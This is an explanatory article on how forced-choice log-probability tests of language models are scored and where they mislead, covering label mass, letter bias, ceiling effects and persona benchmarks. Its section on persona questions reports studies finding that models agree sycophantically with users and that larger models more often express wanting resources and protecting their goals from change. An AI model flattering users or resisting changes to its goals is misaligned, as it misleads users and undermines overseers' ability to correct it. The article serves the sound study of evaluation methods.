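# Measurement validity of forced-choice log-probability evaluations in language models

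## How a forced-choice log-probability test works

A forced-choice log-probability test measures which of a few fixed answers a language model favours, and how strongly. A language model is a program that computes how likely each possible continuation of a text is. The tester writes a question and a set of permitted answers, then reads the probability the model assigns to each answer, so the model doesn't have to write a reply. Researchers use these tests to study factual knowledge, grammatical judgement, consumer choice and attitudes to financial risk, sometimes after telling the model to answer as a persona, meaning a person described to it.

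The format resembles a questionnaire that asks people to tick one box. The layout of a questionnaire can affect which box people tick, so a tick is evidence of their views only to the extent that those views determined the choice. Similarly, the layout of a forced-choice test can affect the log-probabilities read from a model.

### From the question to the score

In *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, a working paper since revised to cover newer models, Mohammadi (2024) asked four language models to choose between two flights from Chicago to Atlanta. Flight A costs $200 and takes five hours, while Flight B costs $350 and takes two. The prompt ends by telling the model to answer with a single letter, A or B. Neither answer is correct, so whichever one the model favours may reflect a preference.

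Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, the units a model works with: a token may be a word, part of a word or a single character. From the whole sequence the model computes one number for every token in its fixed vocabulary. These numbers are the logits. A logit can take any value, and a higher one means that the token is a likelier continuation. A formula called softmax then turns the logits u into next-token probabilities that sum to one:

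p(i) = exp(u_i) / Σ_k exp(u_k)

In ordinary use the software draws a token from this distribution, adds it to the text and starts again. A forced-choice test stops before the draw. The tester looks up the probabilities of "A" and "B" at the position where the answer would begin and takes the log-odds, the difference of their natural logarithms:

z = log p(A) − log p(B)

The log-odds, z, is positive when A is the more likely answer, negative when B is, and zero when they are equally likely. It has no upper or lower limit. Because both probabilities have the same denominator, z also equals the logit of A minus the logit of B. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) builds on this identity. Economists have long inferred how much people value their options by fitting a statistical model of the same form to their choices. With a language model whose internals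 are open, researchers can read the corresponding quantity directly.

For reporting, z converts back into a rescaled probability:

1 / (1 + exp(−z)) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

This is the probability that the model would give to A if the two letters were its only possible replies. On the flight question, Mohammadi obtained 0.438 (log-odds of −0.25) from Meta's Muse Glimmer and 0.915 (log-odds of 2.38) from Google's Gemma 4 12B.

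Rescaling removes the label mass, which is worth examining separately. The label mass is the share of all probability that falls on the permitted labels, or p(A) + p(B) before rescaling. Three invented readings show how it relates to the other numbers.

| p(A) | p(B) | Label mass | Log-odds z | Rescaled probability of A | Preferred label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.505 | 0.485 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.51 | A |
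| 0.980 | 0.010 | 0.99 | 4.58 | 0.99 | A |
| 0.040 | 0.010 | 0.05 | 1.39 | 0.80 | A |

In the bottom row, the model places 95% of its probability outside the two labels, perhaps on the opening of a refusal or of a full sentence, yet the rescaled figure still looks like a firm preference. Label mass can fall this low in practice. Over 48 questions about flights, hotels and smartphones, Mohammadi found that Gemma 4 12B had a median label mass of almost exactly 1 but a minimum of 0.054. Muse Glimmer ranged from 0.774 to 0.971. As Mohammadi notes, z is still defined when label mass is low, but it then compares two replies that the model would seldom give.

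### Four scoring rules

The procedure above uses the label probability, meaning that the prompt attaches a letter to each option and the score is based on the probabilities of those letters. Qian, Samuel and colleagues point out in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) that to do well under this rule, a model has to take in all the options and translate its choice into a symbol. The rule ignores everything after the label, so it can't distinguish "A" as a complete answer from "A" as the first word of a sentence such as "A shorter flight is worth the money". If the tester reports only the rescaled value, readers also can't see the label mass, which is the total probability on the labels. According to *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), the remaining probability usually falls on whitespace, punctuation and the opening words of a line of reasoning.

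When a label is longer than one token, its log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) used the labels SUPPORTS and REFUTES, which the model's tokenizer splits into three and two tokens, respectively. In rare cases, the most likely first token belonged to one label, but the other label was more likely as a whole.

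A second rule drops the letters and scores the full answer text. The prompt contains only the question, and the tester sums the log-probabilities of each answer's tokens as a continuation. The model does not see the alternatives, except in a hybrid version that lists them without letters. Under this rule, the wording of an answer affects its score. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) describes the score as conflating a text's likelihood as an answer with its likelihood as natural language. Length matters too, since every further token lowers the sum. Suppose one answer has three tokens with a probability of 0.3 each and another has ten tokens with a probability of 0.5 each. Summing the log-probabilities selects the short answer (−3.6 versus −6.9), while averaging them per token selects the long one (−0.7 versus −1.2).

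*Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describes the usual ways to correct an answer's log-probability, which are to divide it by the number of tokens or bytes in the answer, or to subtract the answer's log-probability without the question. The subtraction measures how much the question raises the answer's likelihood, not how likely the answer is overall. After any of these corrections, the score is no longer the probability that the model would produce the text.

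The crudest scoring rule records only which label the model prefers. Each question scores 1 or 0, so rescaled probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 get the same score, as in the top two rows of the table. Qian and colleagues describe how, during training, a model's probability for the right answer can rise steadily for a long time while its accuracy does not change, until that answer becomes more probable than the others. Rounding can also distort an average. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the example of a true/false test on which a model's probabilities of a correct answer are spread evenly between one third and one. The mean of these probabilities is 0.67, but it becomes 0.75 if each one is rounded to 0 or 1 before averaging.

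Finally, the tester can sample many answers from the model and count how often each label appears. A label's share of the answers estimates the same probability, with an error that shrinks slowly as the sample grows. For a true value of 0.80, twenty samples give a standard error of 0.09. Small probabilities are the hardest to estimate. A label with a probability of 4% will be missing from about 44% of batches of twenty answers, and in those batches the tester cannot tell it from a label with a probability of one in a million. The share also depends on temperature, a setting by which the software divides all logits before applying softmax. Temperature divides z too, so at 0.5 a probability of 0.80 becomes 0.94, and as the setting approaches zero, the share approaches the result of the preferred-label rule. If the tester discards replies that contain neither letter, as Buchanan and Foster do,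 this method also loses the label mass.

Sampling is often the only rule available for closed commercial models. Some of their interfaces return no log-probabilities, and others return them only for a short list of tokens. *MORABLES* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's list of the 20 most likely tokens consistently included the answer labels. If a label is missing from such a list, its probability is unknown rather than zero.

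These choices can decide what a study concludes. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) compressed a 1.7-billion-parameter model by storing its weights in 4 bits instead of 16. Varying only the scoring method, they measured how compression changed the model's accuracy on 2,000 questions that pair a correct answer with a fabricated one. Accuracy rose by 9.8 points when they scored the full answer text and averaged for length. It rose by 0.8 points, which was not statistically significant, when they used the unaveraged sum. When they scored answer letters, it fell by 13.6 points, or by 7.3 when they averaged over both orders of the options. Across eight small models, the effects of compression under letter scoring and full-text scoring had a correlation of 0.10, whereas noise alone would have lowered the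 correlation only to about 0.77.

Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust*, had already found a similar instability without any compression. They gave four models questions about irony, metaphor, humour and other non-literal language. Three of the models did best with letter scoring, and the fourth did best with freely written answers. Model size seems to be part of the explanation. In *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026), forced-choice prompts worked poorly on small models but did much better than whole-sentence probabilities on the larger Gemma 4 models. Any single scoring rule will therefore favour either small or large models.

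### Why researchers use these tests

Label scoring is appealing partly because it needs only one pass of the model over the prompt, while full-text scoring has to evaluate every candidate answer and sampling needs a run for every reply. Scoring log-probabilities also avoids the need to grade replies. A study of free text has to classify each reply, either by keyword search or with a second language model, called a judge model, and both methods make mistakes. Abbas and colleagues compared such methods with human labels of whether a model had refused a harmful request. A keyword list identified 33% of the refusals, or 60% when they excluded replies chosen because they were known to defeat it. WildGuard, a judge model, identified 95%, but 17% of the replies it marked as refusals were not refusals.

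Reading the probability also makes the average score more precise, because it removes the random variation that sampling adds to each question's score. Miller considers a test in which the model's probability of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Compared with sampling one answer per question, sampling four halves the variance of the average score, and sampling six reduces it by five ninths. Reading the probability reduces it by two thirds, which further sampling can approach but not reach.

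These advantages depend on the kind of model. A base model has learned only to continue text, and it may answer a question by writing more questions. An instruction-tuned model is further trained to respond to users' requests. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before answering. Likelihood scoring gives meaningful results even for base models, and it prevents a model from reasoning in text before it answers. *In Case You Missed It* (2024) cites both as reasons for using it. Preventing reasoning is a limitation when the test is applied to a reasoning model, because the model's first token normally begins its reasoning. Mohammadi turned reasoning off where the model allowed it. The resulting score applies to the model with reasoning off, and the model may answer differently after reasoning.

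### Reliability and construct validity

A precise score can still be unreliable or invalid. Reliability is the degree to which repeated or reworded measurements agree, and construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the property it is said to measure. That property, called the construct, can't be observed directly. Examples include racism, caution and a taste for cheap flights. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) treats the link between a construct and the observable data as an assumption that researchers have to state and defend.

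Suppose a model favours the letter A with log-odds of 2.2, regardless of which option it labels. If A is the cheap flight, the model gives that flight a probability of 0.90 on every run of the flight question. If the two flights are swapped, it gives 0.90 to the expensive one. The result is perfectly repeatable, but it measures the model's preference for the letter rather than for either flight.

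Repeating an unchanged prompt cannot expose an error of this sort, because the same text always produces the same distribution, apart from small numerical differences. The tester has to change something that should not affect the answer. Mohammadi inserted four invisible characters after the flight question, and Muse Glimmer's probability of choosing the cheap flight rose from 0.438 to 0.531, which reversed its preferred answer. Five blank lines lowered Gemma 4 12B's probability from 0.915 to 0.593. These examples were chosen to illustrate the problem, and a broader comparison in the same paper is more favorable to the models. It compared ten harmless edits, such as replacing "Flight" with "Option", with a real change in the price of Flight A, averaging each effect over all combinations of the other changes. In Gemma 4 31B, the price moved the log-odds by a median of 9.42, while no single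 edit moved them by more than 0.59. In Muse Glimmer, the price moved them by 1.51, about as much as the ten edits combined. Both models respond to price, but a result from one wording is a poor measure of how strongly Muse Glimmer does.

Poor reliability also limits how much validity a study can demonstrate. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) gives the rule from psychology that if repeated scores on a test correlate at 0.40, the test can correlate with a perfectly measured outcome at no more than √0.40, or about 0.63. High reliability, however, does not guarantee validity. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models standard questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. They took the answers from written text, so their figures do not transfer directly to log-probabilities, but they used the same kind of fixed answer options.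 Most models answered reworded items about as consistently as people do. Reversing the order of the options reduced consistency far more, and one model kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism questionnaire.

The questionnaire scores also failed to match the models' behaviour in realistic tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored low on sexism but wrote reference letters for women that emphasized their warmth and generosity, a pattern that can hurt applicants for senior posts. Across models, the correlations between scores and behaviour were weakly positive at best, and negative for sexism and racism.

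### Floor, ceiling and chance-level readings

Some measurement failures come from the scale itself. A probability must lie between 0 and 1, and an accuracy cannot exceed 100%. Near the lower limit of such a score (its floor) or the upper limit (its ceiling), real differences produce little or no change in the score. When Mohammadi added blank lines to the flight question, the log-odds of Gemma 4 31B varied over a range of 5.19, while its probability of answering A stayed close to zero. Someone looking only at the probabilities would conclude that blank lines hardly affect this model.

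A common adjustment rescales accuracy so that random guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1, then sets any negative score to 0. A model that does worse than chance therefore gets the same score as one that guesses at random. Qian and colleagues include this adjustment among the options they compare.

A chance-level reading is a score near one half on a question with two options, or log-odds near zero. Such a score has room to move in either direction, but it is hard to interpret because it can have several causes. Buchanan and Foster observe that a model without letter bias should return one half when both options describe the same thing, so the reading may reflect real indifference. It could equally be the average of noisy answers to questions the model cannot follow, or the result of a habit of choosing one letter, which cancels out when the tester averages over both orders. Abbas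 and colleagues remark that models below two billion parameters often sit near floors and chance levels, but larger models can also produce ambiguous readings. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) put eight questions of taste, such as the choice of a café name or a melody, to two of Anthropic's models. The larger model, Opus, scored 0.03 on the study's measure of how extreme its choices were, which is consistent with either having no preference on these questions or choosing the same letter every time.

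## Persona questions put to models of different sizes

Much of the research on how a model's stated character changes with its size uses questions written by language models. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022) had models at Anthropic write 154 sets of test questions, most of them about persona traits. A typical persona question presents a statement that someone with the trait might make, such as a remark about enjoying parties for extraversion, and the model picks one of two fixed answers to indicate whether it would say the same thing. Other sets cover risks from advanced AI or test for sycophancy, the tendency to repeat a user's opinion back to them.

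### Writing and scoring the questions

For the risk questions, Perez and colleagues gave a model a description of a trait, such as an inclination to seek power, and a few examples, then asked it to write a new question with two possible answers. In a separate request, a model marked the answer that displayed the trait. Crowd workers checked samples from the various sets and agreed with 90–100% of the labels. A sycophancy question begins with a short biography in which the user states an opinion about politics, philosophy or research on language technology. It then asks for the model's own view, and the prompt ends with the start of a reply, "I believe the best answer is", so that a letter naturally comes next.

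Under the preferred-label rule, the score is the percentage of questions on which the model gives the matching answer a higher probability than the other one. On the sycophancy questions, a model that guesses will score about 50%.

People wrote roughly a third of the 24,500 risk questions, so researchers can check whether a question's author affects the result. *Improving model written evals for AI safety benchmarking* made this comparison in 2024 by asking two models to answer with a single letter. Claude 3 Haiku chose the power-seeking answer on 25% of the power-seeking questions written by people and 88% of those written by a model. Across all 16 risk categories, the average gap was 23 percentage points for Haiku and 14 for GPT-3.5.

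The human-written questions are not necessarily better. A judge model rated their quality at 7.2 out of 10, against 8.1 for the model-written questions, and both sets contained errors such as missing options and wrong answer keys. The gap in models' results between the two sets shrank to two or three points when a newer model wrote questions on the human authors' topics, so much of the original gap may have come from the topics. The choice of questions affects comparisons between sizes because a score of 88% can rise by only 12 points, while the same model could improve by 75 points on questions where it scores 25%.

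### What a rising score can mean

Perez and colleagues tested models of up to 52 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers whose count is the usual measure of a model's size. They also varied the amount of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's replies guide further training. The largest models agreed with the user on more than 90% of the philosophy and language-technology questions, and agreement rose with size. The amount of feedback training made little difference, and even models without it were sycophantic. Larger models also more often gave answers that expressed a desire to acquire resources and to protect their goals from change.

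Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, gave the sycophancy questions to Google's PaLM models and also found that sycophancy increased with size, by 19.8% from 8 to 62 billion parameters and by another 10.0% from 62 to 540 billion. When they removed the user's opinions from the prompts as a control, the models showed no inherent preference for the answers that had matched those opinions, so the stated opinions must have caused the agreement. It is less clear why larger models respond to them more strongly, but Wei and colleagues suggest in a footnote that larger models may simply be better at working out which option matches the user's opinion.

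If that explanation is right, the trend partly reflects reading comprehension. A small model that cannot connect a biography to an option will score near 50% no matter how much its training has favoured agreement, so its score is not evidence that it answers independently.

The scoring rule adds a further difficulty, because the score depends on how much the log-odds vary across questions as well as on their average. Suppose a model's log-odds in favour of the matching answer are normally distributed across questions, with mean m and standard deviation s. The score is then Φ(m/s), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. Four invented models illustrate this.

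| Invented model | Mean log-odds for the matching answer | Standard deviation across questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 0.5 | 2.0 | 60% |
| 10 billion | 0.5 | 0.5 | 84% |
| 100 billion | 1.5 | 0.5 | 99.9% |
| 1 trillion | 3.0 | 0.5 | 100% |

Between 1 and 10 billion parameters, the score rises by 24 points although the average lean towards the user stays the same. Only the scatter shrinks, perhaps because wording affects the larger model less. Between 100 billion and 1 trillion parameters, the average lean doubles but the score hardly changes. Sharpness alone does not affect the score, because multiplying all log-odds by the same positive number does not change their signs. It would change an average of the rescaled probabilities, so the two summaries can show different trends in the same models.

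The trend with size is also absent from some model families. In a 2023 rerun of the language-technology questions on OpenAI's base models, agreement was only slightly above chance and did not increase with size. The 175-billion-parameter davinci model gave the matching answer an average probability of 53.7%, or 56.7% when the prompt ended with the reply opening that Perez and colleagues had used. Counting preferred answers instead of averaging probabilities gave very similar results, so the scoring rule does not explain the difference from Anthropic's models.

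Much smaller base models have since scored higher. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) followed three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters through training. At the base stage, all three agreed with the user on 71–72% of the questions, averaged over the three topics. These figures come from written answers classified by a judge model, excluding replies with no clear conclusion. Like rescaling to the two labels, this exclusion leaves out whatever the model did instead of choosing, so the figures aren't directly comparable with davinci's. They still suggest that training data and test procedure can matter at least as much as size.

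### Near the ceiling

Yang and colleagues ask which stage of training makes models sycophantic, and they argue that training on human preferences, which is often blamed, plays a secondary role. By the end of training, the three models they studied scored between 91.7% and 93.5%. The smallest, SmolLM3, had an opinion score of 91.8% both before and after the preference stage. That stage could have raised the score by at most 8.2 points, so the lack of change is little evidence about whether it strengthened an existing tendency. The score also didn't fall, although it had plenty of room to do so.

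Results for OLMo 3, a model with 7 billion parameters, show how comparisons between training stages depend on whether changes are measured in percentage points or odds. Training on example replies raised its score 8.0 points, from 71.6% to 79.6%. The last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers software can check, raised it 11.7 points, from 81.8% to 93.5%. The last increase is about one and a half times the first in points, but the first stage multiplied the odds of agreement by 1.5 and the last by 3.2. Neither scale is uniquely correct, so a ranking of training stages that depends on which one is used is fragile. Yang and colleagues also used two other sycophancy tests, so their general conclusion doesn't rest on the opinion questions alone.

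High scores have other possible causes, such as training on many two-option questions in the same format. Researchers have reused the persona questions in steering studies, which alter a model's internal activity to push its answers in one direction or the other. These studies face the same limit when the starting score is already high.

Questions with correct answers help separate agreement from comprehension, because a tester can first check what the model answers when the user gives no opinion. Wei and colleagues gave instruction-tuned PaLM models false sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446. With no opinion in the prompt, every model except the smallest rejected the sums almost every time, while the smallest did better than chance but much worse than the others. When the user claimed to agree with the sums, all the models tended to switch to agreement. Confusion about arithmetic can't explain the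 switch in the larger models, but the smallest model's agreement is harder to interpret.

*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found that, in contrast to the results on opinion questions, larger models were less sycophantic on factual questions, abandoning correct answers less often when a user offered a wrong opinion. The paper also found that stating an opinion tended to raise the average log-probability of the response more in larger models, even when they had given up a correct answer. A high log-probability is therefore poor evidence that a model has resisted the user. Sycophancy also has no single trend with size, since a larger model may follow opinions more closely where nothing else determines the answer but hold on to facts it has learned well.

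*Improving model written evals for AI safety benchmarking* describes a procedure called limit testing, which can show whether a model could have scored differently. The tester describes the trait and asks the model to choose the answers that display it most, then the answers that display it least. If the model can't reach both ends of the scale, the questions may be unclear or mislabelled, or they may trigger refusals. The post used limit testing on GPT-4o mini to check the questions. Running it on each model in a size comparison would also show which small models can't identify the trait at all.

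### Reordering and rewording

A trend in the average score does not show whether each model would give the same answers again. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues examined this in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, using a testing framework called PERSIST. The abstract describes 25 open models with 1 billion to 685 billion parameters. The main questionnaires were the Big Five Inventory, which has 44 statements about broad personality traits such as extraversion, and the Short Dark Triad, which has 27 statements about narcissism, psychopathy and manipulativeness. Models rated each statement from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement).

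PERSIST used software to extract the ratings from the models' written replies. It also recorded log-probabilities, but used them only to calculate perplexity, which here is the inverse of the probability of the model's reply. The results are therefore not forced-choice log-probability scores, but they are close to preferred-label scores because most of the experiments ran at temperature 0, which always selects the most likely token.

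Tosato and colleagues gave each model the questionnaires 250 times, with the questions in a new random order each time, and calculated the standard deviation of each question's ratings. The standard deviation fell as models grew, but it stayed above 0.3 even in models with more than 400 billion parameters. A question rated 4 in nine runs out of ten and 5 in the tenth has a standard deviation of 0.3. The abstract describes this as persistent instability. It may be serious for an application that needs identical answers every time, but on a typical question it is compatible with a model that almost always gives the same rating and sometimes gives an adjacent one.

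Part of the decline with size may be an effect of the scale. Larger models gave more extreme ratings, with higher scores for desirable traits and lower ones for undesirable traits, often beyond the normal human range. Tosato and colleagues warn that this could reduce variability through ceiling effects rather than through real stability. The arithmetic supports them: on a scale from 1 to 5, a set of ratings with mean μ can have a standard deviation of at most

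√((μ − 1)(5 − μ))

On a 1-to-5 scale, the largest possible standard deviation is 2.0 for a mean of 3 but only 0.62 for a mean of 4.9. Ratings taken at temperature 0 can also stay the same while the underlying probabilities change. Consistent with this, larger models clearly varied less in their ratings, but the perplexity of the replies showed no correlation with model size (p = 0.93), so larger models did not assign their replies consistently higher probabilities.

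PERSIST asked the questions one at a time and kept the earlier questions and answers in the prompt, so at temperature 0, reordering the questions can affect a rating only through this history. When Tosato and colleagues removed the history and used paraphrased questions to create variation, models below 50 billion parameters became much more consistent and the four larger ones became less consistent. Some of the large models' apparent advantage therefore comes from how they handle a long series of their own answers, which a single forced-choice question does not involve.

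For the paraphrase test, a model wrote 100 versions of every question and two researchers checked them. Compared with reordering, paraphrasing significantly increased variability in the models of 50 billion parameters or more, but not in the smaller ones. The larger group had only four models, so this is weak evidence of a trend with size. It does show that a model can be relatively stable under one harmless change and less stable under another.

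When models reasoned before answering, their ratings generally varied more from run to run, while the perplexity of their replies usually fell. One likely cause is that the written argument determines the rating, so the model gives the final number a high probability even though a different argument would have led to a different number. The log-probability of an answer after reasoning is therefore a poor guide to how consistently the model would give that answer across runs.

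In *Personality at Scale*, an earlier study from the same group, Tosato, Lemay and colleagues found that models below 5 billion parameters frequently gave invalid replies. Gemma 2B was the exception that produced usable data, but the researchers had to replace its "N/A" replies with 2.5, which they treated as neutral even though the prompt had defined 3 as neutral. A middling score from such a model may partly result from this substitution. PERSIST instead discarded any run with even one invalid reply, which avoids invented ratings but keeps only the runs in which a model followed the format throughout.

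Other kinds of test provide little evidence that larger models are generally less sensitive to wording. In 2026, participants in an AI safety training programme spent five days comparing 14 models on honesty, attempts at persuasion and sycophancy. They used a model to produce 26 variations of their prompts, ranging from typing errors to changes of tone, and had judge models score the written answers. They ranked the models by a general capability index instead of parameter count, and found no clear relationship between capability and sensitivity. The one exception was that presenting a request as hypothetical increased sycophancy less in more capable models, but a few weak Llama models largely accounted for that correlation.

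The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate trend. The honesty and persuasion tests each used two basic prompts, with four repeats of every variation. An average of eight yes-or-no judgements has a standard error of up to 18 percentage points. Many baseline scores were also near 0 or 1, leaving little room for change in one direction.

*SyPS* (2026) measured a related effect, how much social cues in a prompt change a model's answers. The largest model tested, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, was the least sensitive on average, but models with 7 to 14 billion parameters differed widely. Size alone therefore would not have predicted a model's sensitivity.

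### Two senses of consistency

These studies use "consistent" for two properties. A model is consistent within a question if it gives the same answer when the question is reworded or moved. It is consistent across questions if its answers to different questions about one trait agree, for instance if it claims both to enjoy parties and to start conversations with strangers. *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable* (2023) draws this distinction and treats the two as complementary. PERSIST measures the first property. A high score on one of the persona sets written for Perez and colleagues reflects the second, because the model answered many different statements in the same direction.

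A model can answer consistently across different wordings of a question without being consistent across questions, and vice versa. A model that agrees with every statement, however it is worded, is perfectly consistent within each question. But if half of the statements describe an extravert and half an introvert, its answers contradict one another, and it scores 50% for extraversion. Another model may lean towards extraversion on most questions but change a few of its answers with every new wording.

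Psychologists usually measure agreement across questions with Cronbach's alpha. For k questions it is

α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − Σσᵢ² / σₜ²)

where σᵢ² is the variance of the answers to question i across respondents and σₜ² is the variance of the respondents' total scores. When the answers rise and fall together, the totals vary more than the separate questions would suggest, and alpha approaches 1. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) required alpha and two related measures to reach at least 0.70 before it accepted a scale as reliable.

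Alpha requires respondents who differ. With a language model, researchers create that variation by changing the prompt, so the result describes the model together with the chosen prompts. If every prompt yields the top rating on every question, the model can look perfectly stable in PERSIST's terms, but alpha is undefined because both variances are zero.

Alpha also increases with the number of questions. If all questions have equal variances and every pair correlates at only 0.2, ten questions give an alpha of 0.71 and forty give 0.91. Alpha can therefore be high even when any two answers correlate weakly, and a high value doesn't establish that the questions measure a single trait. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) reports acceptable values for every model it tested, and quite high ones for Llama 2 and GPT-4. But it also found that the models'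 answers did not fit the statistical structure of traits that the questionnaire assumes, and it argues that alpha is meaningless as a measure of reliability without that fit.

The effect of size also appears different under the two senses of consistency. According to *Humanizing LLMs* (2025), a survey of psychological tests for language models, personality scores became more reliable as Flan-PaLM grew from 8 to 62 to 540 billion parameters. Another review, *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), describes the findings on reliability as mixed and reports that base models were more consistent than fine-tuned ones on questions about values. A claim that larger models have more consistent personas is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether the same question was repeated or different questions were compared, and how close the answers were to the end of the scale.

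## When the scored letter differs from the written answer

Label scoring normally uses only the probabilities at the first token of a reply, but many models begin with "Sure" or an apology instead of a letter. The most probable letter at that position may then differ from the option the model gives in its full reply. Two 2024 studies measured this difference in models that are now old, and later work has found related failures in newer models.

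### First tokens and full replies

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, tested six instruction-tuned models: Llama 2 Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, two versions of Mistral 7B, and Mixtral 8x7B. They asked each model 414 questions about public issues from Pew Research Center surveys, with the options for each question in ten different orders. The instructions ranged from a request to select one option to a demand that the reply start with a single letter.

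The first-token answer was the label with the highest log-probability, with "Refused" among the options. The written answer came from the complete reply, generated by always choosing the most likely token. To classify the replies, the researchers labelled 2,070 by hand and trained a Mistral 7B model on most of them. It classified 99% of the remaining labelled replies correctly, compared with 55% for simple string matching, so classification errors can explain very little of the mismatch between first-token and written answers.

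On the survey questions, the scored letter differed from the written answer in 66.2% of cases for Llama 2 7B and 13.3% for Llama 2 70B. Refusals were one cause, because a refusal written as a sentence contains no option letter, but the first-token rule still returns one. The 7B model refused about half of the questions, and the 70B model refused fewer than 10%. Many mismatches did not involve refusals. Stricter instructions reduced the mismatch in five of the six models without eliminating it.

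Showing the models a sample question and answer often backfired. The sample ended with "Answer: C", and Llama 2 70B's first-token answer was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32% under the strictest instruction. Its written answers were spread much more evenly, so the sample had changed the scored letter far more than the written replies.

The same study also used MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions, where a mismatch can cost accuracy.

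| Model | Answers that differ | Accuracy, first token | Accuracy, written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 53.9% | 55.6% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 51.2% | 52.0% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 65.9% | 66.3% |

Increasing Llama 2 from 7 to 70 billion parameters raises its accuracy by 19.0 points under first-token scoring but by 14.6 points in the written answers, because first-token scoring underestimates the smaller model's accuracy more. Similar overall accuracies can also hide disagreement on individual questions. The first Mistral model's two accuracies are less than a point apart, but its scored letter differs from its written answer on about one question in seven.

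A follow-up by Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), *Look at the Text*, added Google's Gemma 7B, which had a mismatch rate of 56.8%. Gemma scored 30.2% on MMLU by first token and 50.8% by written answer. It usually began by repeating the word "Answer:", so its letter was the third token. When the researchers added typing errors or reordered the options, scoring the third token instead of the first gave slightly more stable results, but the written answers were still more stable.

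The follow-up also tested PriDe, a method that estimates a model's letter bias and removes it from the scores. In Gemma 7B and Llama 2 7B, whose mismatch rates were above 50%, the written answers showed less letter bias than even the corrected scores. In Mistral 7B v0.2, with a mismatch rate of 10.2%, written and first-token answers changed about equally often when the option order changed. Written answers are therefore more stable mainly when the model was not about to write an option letter.

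On the survey questions, part of that advantage may come from refusals. A model that refuses a question in all ten option orders looks perfectly consistent, although it has expressed no view.

### What rescaling hides

Rescaling the label probabilities to sum to 1 discards their original total, so the score doesn't show whether the scored letter differs from the written answer. If A has a probability of 0.004 and B has 0.001, A scores 80% even though 99.5% of the probability is on other tokens.

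The label mass shows how far a first-token score could be from the written answers. Assume that every reply beginning with a label goes on to choose that option, and that the tester samples at temperature 1. The share of replies choosing A must then be at least p(A). It can be no higher than p(A) plus all the probability outside the two labels, which comes to 1 − p(B):

p(A) ≤ share of replies choosing A ≤ 1 − p(B)

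The width of this range is one minus the label mass. In the example, the true share could be from 0.4% to 99.9%, so the tester can learn almost nothing from the reported 80% about what the model would write. If A had 0.98 and B had 0.01, the range would be only 98% to 99%.

This calculation can be applied to real models using the label masses that Mohammadi reports. Muse Glimmer's median label mass of 0.937 gives a range of 6.3 percentage points, and Gemma 4 12B's minimum of 0.054 gives a range of 94.6 points.

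Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, describe a more extreme case in newer models. Their prompt contains a short note and a reading-comprehension question. The model must estimate how many out of 100 readers who had seen only the note would answer correctly, and reply with 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90. But the reading-comprehension question ends with its own instruction to answer A, B, C or D.

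In one example, Qwen3-4B gave the letter A a probability of almost exactly 1 at the first position, while the five forecast numbers together had about five trillionths. Its full reply was "A" followed by "50" on the next line. It had answered the quoted question before making the forecast. Software that rescales the probabilities of the five numbers at the first position still returns a forecast, with no sign that the model was answering the quoted question there.

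In the Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, an answer letter was the most likely first token on at least 95% of 64 questions. Guo and colleagues then compared the forecasts with whether a reader model answered correctly. They used the AUC, the probability that a question the reader got right received a higher forecast than one it got wrong. The three models averaged 0.493, where guessing gives 0.5.

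Starting the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about" moved the scored position to where a number naturally follows. The median probability on the permitted numbers (the label mass) rose above 0.99, and the AUC rose to 0.615. The forecasts were still poor, with a mean squared error of 0.254, slightly worse than the 0.250 from always predicting 50%. A high label mass means the model is choosing among the permitted answers, but the choice may still be uninformative.

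The problem persisted in the larger Qwen3-32B, which had a median label mass of 0.004 on the original prompt, much higher than the smaller models' but still far below one half. Supplying the opening phrase raised it to 0.999.

### When low label mass is misleading

A very low label mass does not prove that a rescaled score is worthless. lm-polygraph, a software library for estimating how confident models are, prompts a model to judge whether its own answer is true and, by default, reads the log-probability of the word "True". But the prompt labels the choices "(A) True" and "(B) False", and Guo and colleagues found that Qwen3 models usually favoured a letter over either word. On MMLU questions, "True" and "False" had a median combined probability of about one ten-billionth or less.

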